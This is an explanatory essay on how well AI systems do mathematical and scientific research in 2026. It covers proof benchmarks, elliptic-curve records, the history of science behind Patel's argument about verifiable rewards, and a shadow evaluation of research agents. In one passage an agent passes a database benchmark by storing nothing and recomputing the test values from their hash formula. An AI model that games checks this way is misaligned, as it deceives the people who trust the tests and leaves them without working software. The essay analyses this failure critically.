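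If distance from the literature was the obstacle in June, it mattered less by October. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the new problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, which combines several companies' models, solved nine for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven for $36. Each had solved two fewer in June. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against pooling the two rounds because the organisers changed both the problems and the scoring. The new scoring penalised wrong answers with negative marks, to encourage systems to withhold an answer when they had no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege, Anthropic's entry, withheld answers to five problems and got three of the other five right.

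The referees also scored writing quality and whether an answer credited earlier work, neither of which Lean can check. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited the literature adequately. ProofCouncil had seven that did, but a third of its answers received a negative average score for writing. The answers did much better on correctness than on writing or citation. This is consistent with training having favoured what a verifier can grade, but the scores can't establish the cause, since developers may also have put less effort into citation and prose.

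First Proof leaves the choice of problem to people by design. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems they had already solved, with proofs of at most twelve pages. A system that scored ten out of ten would have shown that it can prove what a mathematician needs, which is valuable, but a mathematician would still have chosen the problem.

### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

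An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rational points are the solutions in which x and y are both fractions. A line through two of them usually meets the curve at a third, so a few starting points can generate infinitely many others. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the rational points. A mathematician can show that a curve has rank at least 30 by listing 30 independent points, which a computer can check.

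The search for elliptic curves of high rank looks ideal for AI. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* set the task of finding a curve of rank at least 30, one more than the record. Constructing such curves seemed so difficult that Epoch AI hoped an AI's solution would involve a useful new idea. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and then at least 31, and Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI. In October Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li raised the record to 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on a social network for mathematicians.

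The search for high-rank elliptic curves has produced new examples, but seemingly not the new idea that was hoped for. In *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on AI and mathematics, Konstantin Kakaes presented the search on 19 November as an example of AI's current limits. The new curves all came from a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, which slices a suitable surface to obtain promising curves. Li estimates that he and others have examined about 10 billion billion curves, of which three have a rank of at least 32. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three, thinks it would take a new idea to make progress on the deeper question of whether ranks have an upper limit. Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that anyone has such an idea.

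Epoch AI's target was a reasonable stand-in for insight, but it failed because a record that had been hard to beat yielded to much more searching with a known method. The case is weaker evidence about what AI cannot do, since humans haven't found the missing idea either, and Li did discover several new surfaces that work about as well as Elkies's. The Riemann proof also appeared the day after the column, so "only searches more widely" is not a good description of the best current models.

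### A fast database that stored nothing

A program has to work under real-world conditions that a mathematical definition can leave out, and a test can miss some of them. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an agent asked to write a key-value store, a simple database in which a user saves a value under a name, called a key, and later uses the key to retrieve it. The agent's goal was to make the store handle as many requests per second as possible.

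One version ran about six times faster than any before it and passed every correctness test. Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), a set of notes on a talk by Stoica, explains how. The benchmark produced its test values by applying a fixed formula, a hash function, to each key. The agent noticed this and stopped storing anything. When a test requested a value, the program recalculated it:

```
get(key) = hash(key)
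```

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper that Stoica co-wrote, describe the process that led to this. An agent keeps revising a program P until an evaluator E accepts it:

```
E(P, R, M) = pass
```

R is the list of written requirements, and M is a model (not a language model) of the conditions in which the program will run. R only approximates what the users actually want, and the difference between the two is the "requirement gap". M only approximates the real world, where the users will run the program, and that difference is the "model gap".

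| Gap | In the database example | Can a formal proof close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | Nobody had written that the database must store the values users supply. | No |
| Model gap | The test values followed a formula, while real users' values can be anything. | No |
| Evaluation gap: a program breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions and still passes | None. The program did what the requirements said, on the values the benchmark supplied. | Yes |

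The requirement gap and the model gap need separate fixes. More varied test data would have exposed this trick, but the requirement would still have been missing. If the requirement had been added but the data had stayed predictable, a program could still have passed the tests without storing anything. Even a formal proof would show only that the program satisfies the requirement R under the model M, and neither R nor M was right.

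Murat Demirbas, who writes *Metadata* and works on formal specification, objects that the example makes the problem look harder than it is. He argues that a specialist would have written down at once that a database must store data, because writing a specification means stating what everyone else finds too obvious to mention. He seems right about this omission, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to state the requirement. But their more general claim still holds. People recognise unacceptable behaviour more easily than they can list it beforehand, and they change their minds when they see a program at work, so nobody can certify that a list of requirements is complete. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and leaves the requirement gap to human approval and the model gap to evidence from the running system.

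The model gap is much older than AI. In his talk, Stoica recalled that an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive missile attack in October 1960. Its radar was picking up its own signal reflected off the rising moon, which the designers had not accounted for.

Metadata suggests that these gaps explain where agents succeed. Mathematics has no model gap because a proof doesn't have to match anything beyond the axioms, and stating a theorem precisely usually closes most of the requirement gap. Improving an existing program is similar, since the old version shows what the new one must do. In a Berkeley seminar, students gave agents a fixed objective and a published result as a baseline, and ten of twelve beat the baseline. Stoica nevertheless thinks AI can't yet come up with new research ideas.

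Even in mathematics, the requirement gap can be larger than it appears. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, explains that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof needed a stronger assumption at one point, so it proved a weaker result than the written version. When OpenAI released its 372 results, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The Riemann proof was more reliable in this respect because it used a vetted statement from Mathlib. An experiment on how birds navigate has no such protection from either gap. A caged bird may not behave like a migrating one, and the researcher may realize halfway through that the question was badly posed.

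### Would a maintainer merge it?

Maintainers of open-source software judge what tests miss. They decide whether to add a proposed change to the project, and may reject working code because it duplicates an existing function or will be hard to maintain. The coding company Cognition built a benchmark called FrontierCode around this judgment. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each, and turned their standards into a list of criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Other solutions receive a weighted score for the criteria they meet.

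Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more weight on what a programmer should infer without being told. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when a parallel part has the same bug, and a thorough agent fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 49.1%, the highest score in its comparison.

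The 49% score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49% of the model's work. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for lesser faults, so the share that clears them must be at least as high as the score. Human code isn't a perfect standard either. For 80% of the tasks, Cognition's final reference solution differed from the one the project had merged, and in one case its audit found a security hole in the merged code.

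FrontierCode also suggests that the requirement gap is partly a matter of effort. Maintainers could write down much of their judgment when given 40 hours per task. But unlike most scientists, they already knew what a good solution to each task looked like.

### The case for a flood of correct results

A checker can't assess a result's importance, but this may matter less than it seems. Elliptic curves were a mathematical curiosity for centuries, and they now help secure web browsing. If people often learn what a result is good for only after they have it, a machine that produces many correct results is useful even if it can't identify the important ones.

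In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results in OpenAI's October release. The new method for computing Fourier transforms, for instance, is so slightly faster that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. But he thinks critics who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematical progress eventually advances science and technology. He was also unmoved by the Association for Human Mathematics' complaint that mathematicians had not asked for the work, since nobody had asked Ramanujan for his strange identities either.

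The argument is convincing about the value of the results. It offers less evidence about whether models can choose problems worth solving, because OpenAI's model received a list of open problems that mathematicians already considered major. That choice matters because a machine that produced true statements at random would always be correct, but almost all its output would be worthless.

Aaronson also expects practical benefits only if and when mathematicians understand the new ideas, unless people are content to leave the understanding to AI too. Immediately after the release, almost nobody understood any of the proofs. The number of papers is probably not the main obstacle. In October about thirty First Proof reviewers met for two days to grade at most 45 answers, or roughly 1.3 days of one reviewer's time per answer. At that rate, 372 papers would take about 500 working days, which is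 manageable for a profession of thousands. But the reviewers were grading answers to problems whose known solutions ran to at most twelve pages. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, although she also thought there was a lot to learn from it.

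## Why is scientific progress hard to turn into a reward?

Hardly anyone understood OpenAI's October proofs when they came out, but mathematicians could be confident that the ones Lean had accepted were correct. Natural scientists seldom get such a clear answer. Astronomers argued for generations about whether the Earth moves, and for much of that time some of the best evidence seemed to favour a stationary Earth. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, Dwarkesh Patel uses this and other episodes to answer people who expect AI to excel at science because experiments can check theories much as tests check code.

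Patel's argument combines four claims:

- Scientists may wait decades or centuries for the observation that decides between two theories.
- Even then, the observation does not single out one theory, because scientists can explain a surprising result in several ways.
- A better theory may at first predict worse than the one it later replaces.
- Scientists choose between theories by judgments that nobody can fully put into words, and their standards change during the work.

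Of the four problems, Patel says least about changing standards. A reader who replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site put this more sharply, saying that reinforcement learning needs a fixed objective, while researchers argue about what the objective should be. The problems need different remedies, since waiting helps when a verdict comes late but not when the wrong theory scores better. The history supports some of the claims much better than others.

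### Stellar parallax

Aristarchus of Samos, a Greek astronomer of the third century BC, proposed that the Earth travels around the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift against more distant ones over the year, just as a raised finger shifts against the background when you look at it with one eye and then the other. Astronomers call this shift stellar parallax, and nobody could detect it for two thousand years, until Friedrich Bessel measured it in 1838. The shift he measured was about a third of an arcsecond, or roughly one ten-thousandth of a degree. Tycho Brahe, the best observer before the telescope, could measure positions to about one arcminute, nearly 200 times larger.

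A reward for agreeing with observation would have counted the missing parallax against Aristarchus for 2,000 years. More naked-eye observations wouldn't have helped, because they would have shown the same lack of movement. Patel calls this a 2,000-year verification loop in his introduction to *Michael Nielsen*, the Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the quantum physicist that led to Patel's essay.

The figure of 2,000 years exaggerates the delay. Patel writes that a strict falsificationist would have had to wait until 1838 to reject Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles a stationary Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. But in the 1720s James Bradley found another yearly shift in the stars, caused by the Earth's motion changing the apparent direction of their light. This was direct evidence that the Earth moves, more than a century before Bessel, and Newton's theory of gravity had already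 persuaded many astronomers. Counting from 1543, when Nicolaus Copernicus revived the idea in detail, the delay was generations rather than millennia, which is still longer than any developer could wait for a training score.

### Delay and noise in numbers

Even much shorter delays would be a serious problem. A verifier that takes 10 seconds can grade about 3 million attempts a year on one machine, while a laboratory running one six-week experiment at a time can grade about nine. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from roughly 5.3 million graded attempts. Grading that many would take the machine about 20 months and the laboratory about 610,000 years.

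A thousand laboratories working in parallel would reduce that to about 610 years. Adding more would eventually stop helping, because each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced. R1-Zero took 10,400 steps, so even with unlimited laboratories, waiting six weeks at each step would take about 1,200 years, compared with 29 hours if each wait were 10 seconds. Developers could use fewer, larger steps or keep training while waiting for earlier results, but these changes would have to save an enormous amount of time.

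Experiments also give wrong answers, and this makes each verdict worth less. Suppose good work should earn +1 and bad work −1, but the verdict comes out wrong with probability e. The average reward for good work is then

```
(1 − e) × (+1) + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e
```

and the average for bad work is −(1 − 2e). The errors have shrunk the difference between good and bad by a factor of 1 − 2e. Random variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of verdicts, so a difference half as large takes four times as much data to detect. The data needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

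| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Data needed, compared with error-free verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough |

At an error rate of 0.4, a laboratory with a six-week experiment would need almost three years to learn what it could have learned from one reliable run. These figures are illustrative, and real error rates vary greatly between fields.

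The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. The missing parallax was a worse kind of error because every observer made it for the same reason. If verdicts on some type of theory are wrong more than half the time, 1 − 2e becomes negative, and more data trains the model more firmly in the wrong direction.

### Copernicus against Ptolemy

In the system that Ptolemy set out in the second century AD, a planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around the Earth on a larger one. The epicycle's centre appears to move at a uniform speed only from an off-centre point called the equant. Copernicus disliked the equant and proposed a model with the Sun near the centre and a moving Earth. Patel writes that Copernicus's model was no simpler than Ptolemy's and predicted less accurately than Ptolemy's, which had accumulated millennia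 of correcting epicycles.

The historian Owen Gingerich's *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975) supports only part of this. It compares the planetary positions that sixteenth-century astronomers published with the true positions, which Gingerich calculated. The errors were about as large after Copernicus as before, reaching roughly 5° for Mars in both cases. Copernicus needed 18 circles where Ptolemy needed 15, so Patel is right about simplicity, at least by that count.

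The story that astronomers kept adding epicycles to Ptolemy's system is a myth. Gingerich recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the standard planetary tables from the thirteenth century onwards, and found that they used Ptolemy's original scheme, with one epicycle for each outer planet. The leading almanac-maker of the early 1500s still used it. Astronomers had recorded hardly any observations before 1450, so they had little basis for adding corrections.

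Brahe compared both systems with his own observations between 1564 and 1601. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects the results from his notebooks. A few of them show how much the winner depended on the choice of test:

| Observation | Error of the Ptolemaic prediction | Error of the Copernican prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mars, 6 June 1591 | 4° 21′ | 0° 8′ |
| Mars, 25 October 1595 | 0° 7′ | 1° 59′ |
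| Jupiter, 12 June 1591 | 1° 46′ | 0° 20′ |
| Venus, 13 April 1589 | 1° 0′ | 1° 49′ |
| The Sun, 17 March 1587 | 0° 14′ | 0° 31′ |

Copernicus's predictions were usually closer for Mars and Jupiter, and Ptolemy's for Venus and the Sun. Copernicus did better than Patel suggests, although some of his advantage may have come from newer numbers, since the Ptolemaic tables were three centuries older. A reward for accuracy would have favored one theory or the other depending on which planets and dates were tested.

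Such a reward might well have favoured a third option, adjusting the numbers in Ptolemy's model. Ptolemy made two small offsets in the model equal. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (Rushkin, 2015) shows that setting them in the ratio 5 to 3 would have made the model substantially more precise and perhaps delayed its rejection. An algorithm that made small changes to the model to reduce its errors could have found this improvement without ever considering a moving Earth.

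Copernicus did have one real advantage in 1543. In his system, observations fix the size of every orbit relative to the Earth's, which also puts the planets in a definite order, whereas Ptolemy's mechanism for each planet could be any size as long as its proportions stayed the same. *Modeling the History of Astronomy* (2013), which describes a teaching exercise on the rival systems, adds that a simple Copernican model fits the data as well as a Ptolemaic one without special constraints. The planets' occasional backward motion across the sky also follows from the Earth's movement.

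So a reward for explaining more with fewer independent assumptions could have favoured Copernicus from the start. But Brahe's system, which kept the Earth still, has the same relative motions and so shared these advantages. Somebody would also have had to decide that fixed proportions mattered more than the number of circles. Gingerich thinks Copernicus made that choice on largely aesthetic grounds, without new observations to prompt it.

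### When the score leads away from the goal

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied a similar problem in a much simpler setting in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved small neural networks that steered simulated robots through mazes. One version of their program favoured networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. The other favoured networks whose robots ended up somewhere new, regardless of how close that was to the exit.

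In the harder maze, the direct route towards the exit led into dead ends, so a robot had to move away from the exit first to reach it. Selecting for closeness to the exit solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting for novelty solved it in 39. Such an objective is usually called "deceptive" because improving the score leads away from the solution. Adjusting Ptolemy's offsets looks much like entering one of those dead ends.

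Novelty search can fail when there are endless ways to do something new. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of a maze, the robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off indefinitely, and novelty search rarely found the exit. Someone could likewise invent new but worthless theories forever, so novelty cannot replace a test of quality in science, though it may help a search escape from a dead end.

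One objection to Patel, also suggested by the maze, is that a dip in the score blocks a solver that moves in small steps but not one that can jump across it. In 1609 Johannes Kepler, working from Brahe's observations, published his discovery that planets move in ellipses, which first allowed a Sun-centred system to predict their positions consistently. A solver that proposed ellipses straight away would have scored well on accuracy without going through Copernicus's circles. Another reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests that the path from Copernicus to Kepler to Newton may reflect the limits of human computation, and that a more powerful system might reach Newton's theory more directly.

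Language models can in principle make jumps of this sort, because a single attempt can contain an entirely different theory even though training changes the weights gradually. But training will rarely reward a model for proposing an ellipse around the Sun if the model almost never proposes one. In the interview, Patel doubted that training on planetary positions would ever lead a model to switch to a Sun-centred system. Nielsen was more hopeful, and suggested forcing a complicated model to give simpler and simpler explanations.

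### Neptune, Vulcan and the blame for a failed prediction

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed Uranus straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet must be to cause this, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position on their first night of searching. In 1859 he reported a similar discrepancy for Mercury, whose elongated orbit was rotating slightly too fast, by about 43 arcseconds per century by later figures. He again suspected unseen matter. An amateur astronomer said he had watched the proposed planet, Vulcan, cross the Sun, and received the Legion of Honour for it. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity, a new theory of gravity.

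Rewarding a model for predicting Neptune in 1846 would have made it more likely to propose another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, which was the wrong answer. A verdict on Vulcan could also have been wrong in the first year and right later, as it was when an amateur astronomer received an award for claiming to have seen the planet. Nielsen, a guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast, says that nobody could have told the two cases apart beforehand, so astronomers had to pursue both.

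The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the underlying problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it requires other assumptions. For Uranus the reasoning went like this:

If Newton's theory is correct, the known planets are the only ones that matter, the observations are accurate, and the calculations are correct, then Uranus will be at position P.

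Uranus is not at position P.
Therefore at least one of the four assumptions is false.
```

When an observation contradicts a prediction, logic shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, not which one. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine extended the point in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. Imre Lakatos gives an imaginary example in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), in which positions measured with a radio telescope contradict a theory of gravity. Astronomers may reject that theory, but they could equally reject the theory of radio waves they used to interpret the signals.

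Reinforcement learning has a milder version of this problem. When a proof fails, GRPO penalises its good steps along with the bad ones, but these errors average out over many thousands of attempts. Astronomers had only one Uranus and one Mercury, so they couldn't average over many similar cases.

Even the person who ran an experiment may change his mind about which theory it supports. Lakatos gives an example in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. Physicists once thought that light travelled through a substance called the ether. In 1881 Albert Michelson looked for an "ether wind" caused by the Earth's motion, found none, and concluded that the Earth drags the ether along. Hendrik Lorentz then showed that Michelson had miscalculated, and that the rival theory of a largely stationary ether predicted only half the effect he had expected. Michelson and Edward Morley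 repeated the experiment in 1887 and still found no wind. Ten years later Michelson looked again at a greater height, where he thought the dragging theory predicted a wind, found none, and decided that the stationary ether theory was right after all.

A grader who followed Michelson's judgment would have rewarded the dragged ether in 1881 and the stationary ether in 1897. Physicists later abandoned both.

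### Prout's hypothesis and a change of definition

In 1815, the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements were exact whole multiples of hydrogen's. Le Moyne College's *Prout's hypothesis* explains that he had noticed many of the weights were close to whole multiples. He also speculated that hydrogen was the raw material of the other elements.

Chlorine's atomic weight, about 35.5, didn't fit Prout's law that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Some of Prout's supporters blamed imperfect experiments, and others proposed using half or a quarter of hydrogen's weight as the basic unit. More precise measurements then put chlorine at 35.46, which fits neither whole numbers nor simple fractions. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas started his measurements almost convinced that Prout was right, but by 1860 he had concluded that the law was an illusion.

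The explanation is that chlorine atoms come in two weights, close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one:

```
(3 × 35 + 1 × 37) / 4 = 35.5
```

Such variants of an element are called isotopes. They behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so chemical purification could not have separated them. Chemists had assumed since John Dalton's atomic theory that all atoms of an element weigh the same. Francis Aston, who identified many isotopes in 1919 and 1920, wrote in *Isotopes and Atomic Weights* that scientists had treated this as an article of faith for more than a century.

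This case best supports the claim that standards change during the work. In 1860 a verifier for "pure element" would presumably have tested whether chemists could separate the sample any further. Ordinary chlorine would have passed, although it is a mixture by a later standard. Anyone who knew what "even" meant could see the mistake in the faulty Lean definition of an even number, but nobody in 1860 could have corrected the definition of an element, because changing it was part of the discovery.

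The history gives weaker support to the moral Patel draws. He presents Prout's followers as the stubborn defenders a correct idea needs while the evidence is against it. He took the story from Lakatos, who admits in a footnote in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume that it is a rational reconstruction and not what happened. In Lakatos's main text, Prout knows about the anomalies and blames impure samples, but according to the footnote, the real Prout denied that there were any anomalies and put chlorine's atomic weight at exactly 36.

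Prout's defenders did not find the answer either. William Crookes came close in 1886, when he suggested that an element with a listed weight of 40 might include some atoms of 39 or 41 (*The isotope effect*, 2011). But Lakatos reports that the detailed theories Crookes built on this idea failed. Frederick Soddy took the decisive step through research on radioactivity, when he found substances that chemists could not tell apart even though their atomic weights differed.

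*Making isotopes matter* (Hughes, 2009) shows how people joined the two stories afterwards. In 1912 Aston and his employer J. J. Thomson found that neon produced two traces, at weights of about 20 and 22. They thought the heavier one was a new element and named it "meta-neon". Aston later adopted other physicists' interpretation of his results, and in a 1922 book he gave isotopes a prehistory that began with Prout. The century-long wait for a verdict is therefore partly a story that scientists put together in hindsight.

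Penalising Prout would also probably have been right. He had claimed that the elements' weights are exact multiples of hydrogen's, and Stas was right that they are not. Later physicists revived a related idea about individual atoms, but even their weights are only approximately whole numbers.

### Can anyone score progress itself?

If agreement with experiment is too slow or ambiguous, one could try to score the other qualities that scientists value. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed five standards for a good theory in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977): accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in suggesting new research. He thought scientists broadly share these standards but can still disagree, because the standards are imprecise and often conflict.

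The dispute over Copernicus shows both problems. Simplicity favoured Ptolemy if it meant fewer circles, and Copernicus if it meant fixed proportions. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time was incompatible with a moving Earth. Nobody could measure fruitfulness until later astronomers had done the work. A program could add up five such scores, but its designer would have to choose the weights, which would largely determine which theory scored higher.

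Kuhn had earlier suggested that a failing theory gives warning signs. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he wrote that before Copernicus, the complexity of Ptolemaic astronomy was growing much faster than its accuracy. A machine could measure that fairly easily. But Gingerich looked for evidence of this in the published tables and couldn't find it. Astronomers in 1500 were using Ptolemy's scheme with much the same numbers, so this measure would have given no warning.

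Lakatos wanted a more objective standard, and his proposal looks like a reward function. He judged "research programmes", which are series of theories that share central assumptions. A programme is progressive if each new theory predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if its defenders only patch it to fit results they already know. The Newtonian programme was progressive when astronomers used it to predict Neptune. It would have been degenerating if they had gone on to explain Vulcan's absence with a cloud of dust, and the missing dust with a faulty instrument.

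A program might be able to do part of the scoring, since Lakatos thought logical analysis could show at once whether a theory makes a new prediction. Finding out whether the prediction comes true may take indefinitely long. Later in the same essay, he argued that it may also take time to recognise that a result is new. Niels Bohr used a theory of the atom to derive a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen emits. Johann Balmer had published the formula decades earlier, so Bohr seemed at first only to have explained a known fact. Lakatos argued that once Bohr's theory had succeeded in other ways, physicists could see the result as a new fact about the energy of electrons.

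Lakatos also wanted scientists to protect a young programme for a while, even when it lags behind an established rival. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules trailed its competitor for decades before Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski's work on the jittering of tiny particles put it ahead in 1905. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out that a degenerating programme can recover, so a judgment against it is never final. This is sensible advice for a scientific community, but it doesn't specify how long to wait, and a training algorithm would need that number.

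### How much of the argument survives?

Patel's cases mostly involve theories that overturned a field, and he limits his conclusion to "big conceptual breakthroughs". Much basic science is less dramatic and gets answers sooner. For example, a biologist can rotate the magnetic field around caged birds and see, within one migration season, which way they turn. Lakatos himself wrote that experiments routinely decide between successive versions of a theory within the same programme, and that only contests between whole programmes take a long time to settle.

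Some breakthroughs also passed a test quickly. Observers found Neptune on their first night of searching, and general relativity matched Mercury's orbit as soon as Einstein did the calculation. His theory fit data that astronomers had held for decades better than the old theory did, so a verifier with a list of unexplained measurements could have rewarded it immediately.

A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objects that some of the most valuable science is in biology, where experiments are fairly fast and better simulations could speed up the work further. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, shows what is possible when scientists have collected enough answers. Nielsen notes in the interview that it depended on about 180,000 measured structures, which took decades of laboratory work and several billion dollars, and he regards it mainly as a success of data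 collection. So researchers can sometimes turn a scientific question into a checkable one, but collecting the answers to check against may cost far more than building the model.

Another objection is that people can learn to do science without being rewarded for whole discoveries. Copernicus died in the year his book appeared, and no one had rewarded him for overturning astronomy. Scientists evidently learn from other things, such as teachers, other people's papers and many small successes and failures. Language models also learn from papers, during pretraining, so the lack of a reward for whole discoveries doesn't by itself show that models can't make them.

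This comparison has a limit, because we remember the scientists who turned out to be right. Michelson, Lorentz and Henri Poincaré were among the best physicists of their time, but Nielsen says none of them ever fully accepted Einstein's conclusions about space and time. Most physicists had accepted Einstein's view well before about 1940, when measurements on fast-moving particles showed directly that time passes more slowly for them. The good judgment may have come more from the community than from any one member, as different people backed different ideas and the better ideas gradually won support.

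Patel draws a similar lesson and wants AI scientists with varied biases who pursue their ideas stubbornly for decades. Training against a verifier can reduce that variety, as when mathematical training narrowed the range of K2-Horizon's smallest model. But developers can measure and encourage variety, and they can run one system many times with different starting assumptions. Continuing to work on unpopular ideas may even be cheaper with machines than with people, who need salaries and careers.

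Developers can also reward parts of a discovery separately. Le Verrier's work on Neptune included a long calculation, which a program could check, and a predicted position, which a telescope could check in one night. It also included a decision to suspect an unseen planet rather than an error in Newton's law. A reward for the calculation and the prediction would have worked well in 1846. The decision is much harder to grade, because Le Verrier made essentially the same one about Mercury, with equally good reasons, and was wrong.

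## What happens when AI agents are given an open research question?

Models might have acquired some scientific judgment from the papers in their pretraining data or from practice on easier problems, even if nobody can reward it directly. Most tests of AI in research can't show whether models have this judgment, because the tests set a target that a program can measure. In May 2026, for example, Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. This was useful AI research, but somebody had already chosen the question and the measure of success.

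In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a paper that had been written but not yet made public. The agent had several days to answer it and made the research choices itself. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The team calls this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent shadows the original study without seeing it. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

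### Two questions and six days

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The first paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and others, was about the "personas" of language models, meaning their stable habits of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether one can describe a persona as a position in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's weights.

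The second question came from the University of Toronto and concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For instance, a hospital could give it the records and diagnoses of past patients and ask it to diagnose new ones. If the new patients differ from the old, the predictions may get worse without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data changes harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct diagnoses for the new patients and exploit something special about this type of model.

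A program can measure how well a given alarm works on a given dataset, but the agent had to choose the datasets, invent the alarm and interpret the measurements.

Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that lets a model use tools, start helper agents and keep working for days). Each agent had $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments on graphics processors (GPUs), its own virtual computer and access to the web. It could have its drafts reviewed by a helper agent that saw only the finished paper, and by three outside AI reviewing tools.

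The original authors helped set these budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. During the runs, the team fixed a bug in OpenClaw and extended the deadline from five days to six. It also asked both agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were nearly unreadable.

### The grades

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
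| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so the reasons for these two rejections are more informative than the rejections themselves.

The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model and found that none made a good alarm. It then concluded that no alarm based on the model's internals could beat one that ignored them. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer from Toronto, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent also proposed an alarm based only on how confident the model's predictions were, but Nguyen found that other researchers had already published essentially the same idea. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored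 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real changes.

The Personas agent trained models to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical. To measure each trait, it mostly counted words from a list for that trait. David Africa, the reviewer from the AI Security Institute, objected that this was potentially circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the count could rise even if the training had changed little else. Africa also saw no principled reason for choosing those five traits.

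Both reviewers were nevertheless impressed by the literature reviews, and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also considered one of the Personas agent's findings significant. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training only on the *style* of such answers did not have this effect.

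The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Before the runs, the team had asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Eleven answered a question about whether an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, and nine of them expected this to happen, but neither agent got stuck. The collaborators also gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

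### How the projects went wrong

The team read the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure. The first was poor judgment about how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The Personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. It tested the first, saw some encouraging results and settled on it after five hours without trying the others. Both agents also misjudged their reviews. One outside reviewing tool was much more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts, yet both agents cited its verdict as important context in their final reports.

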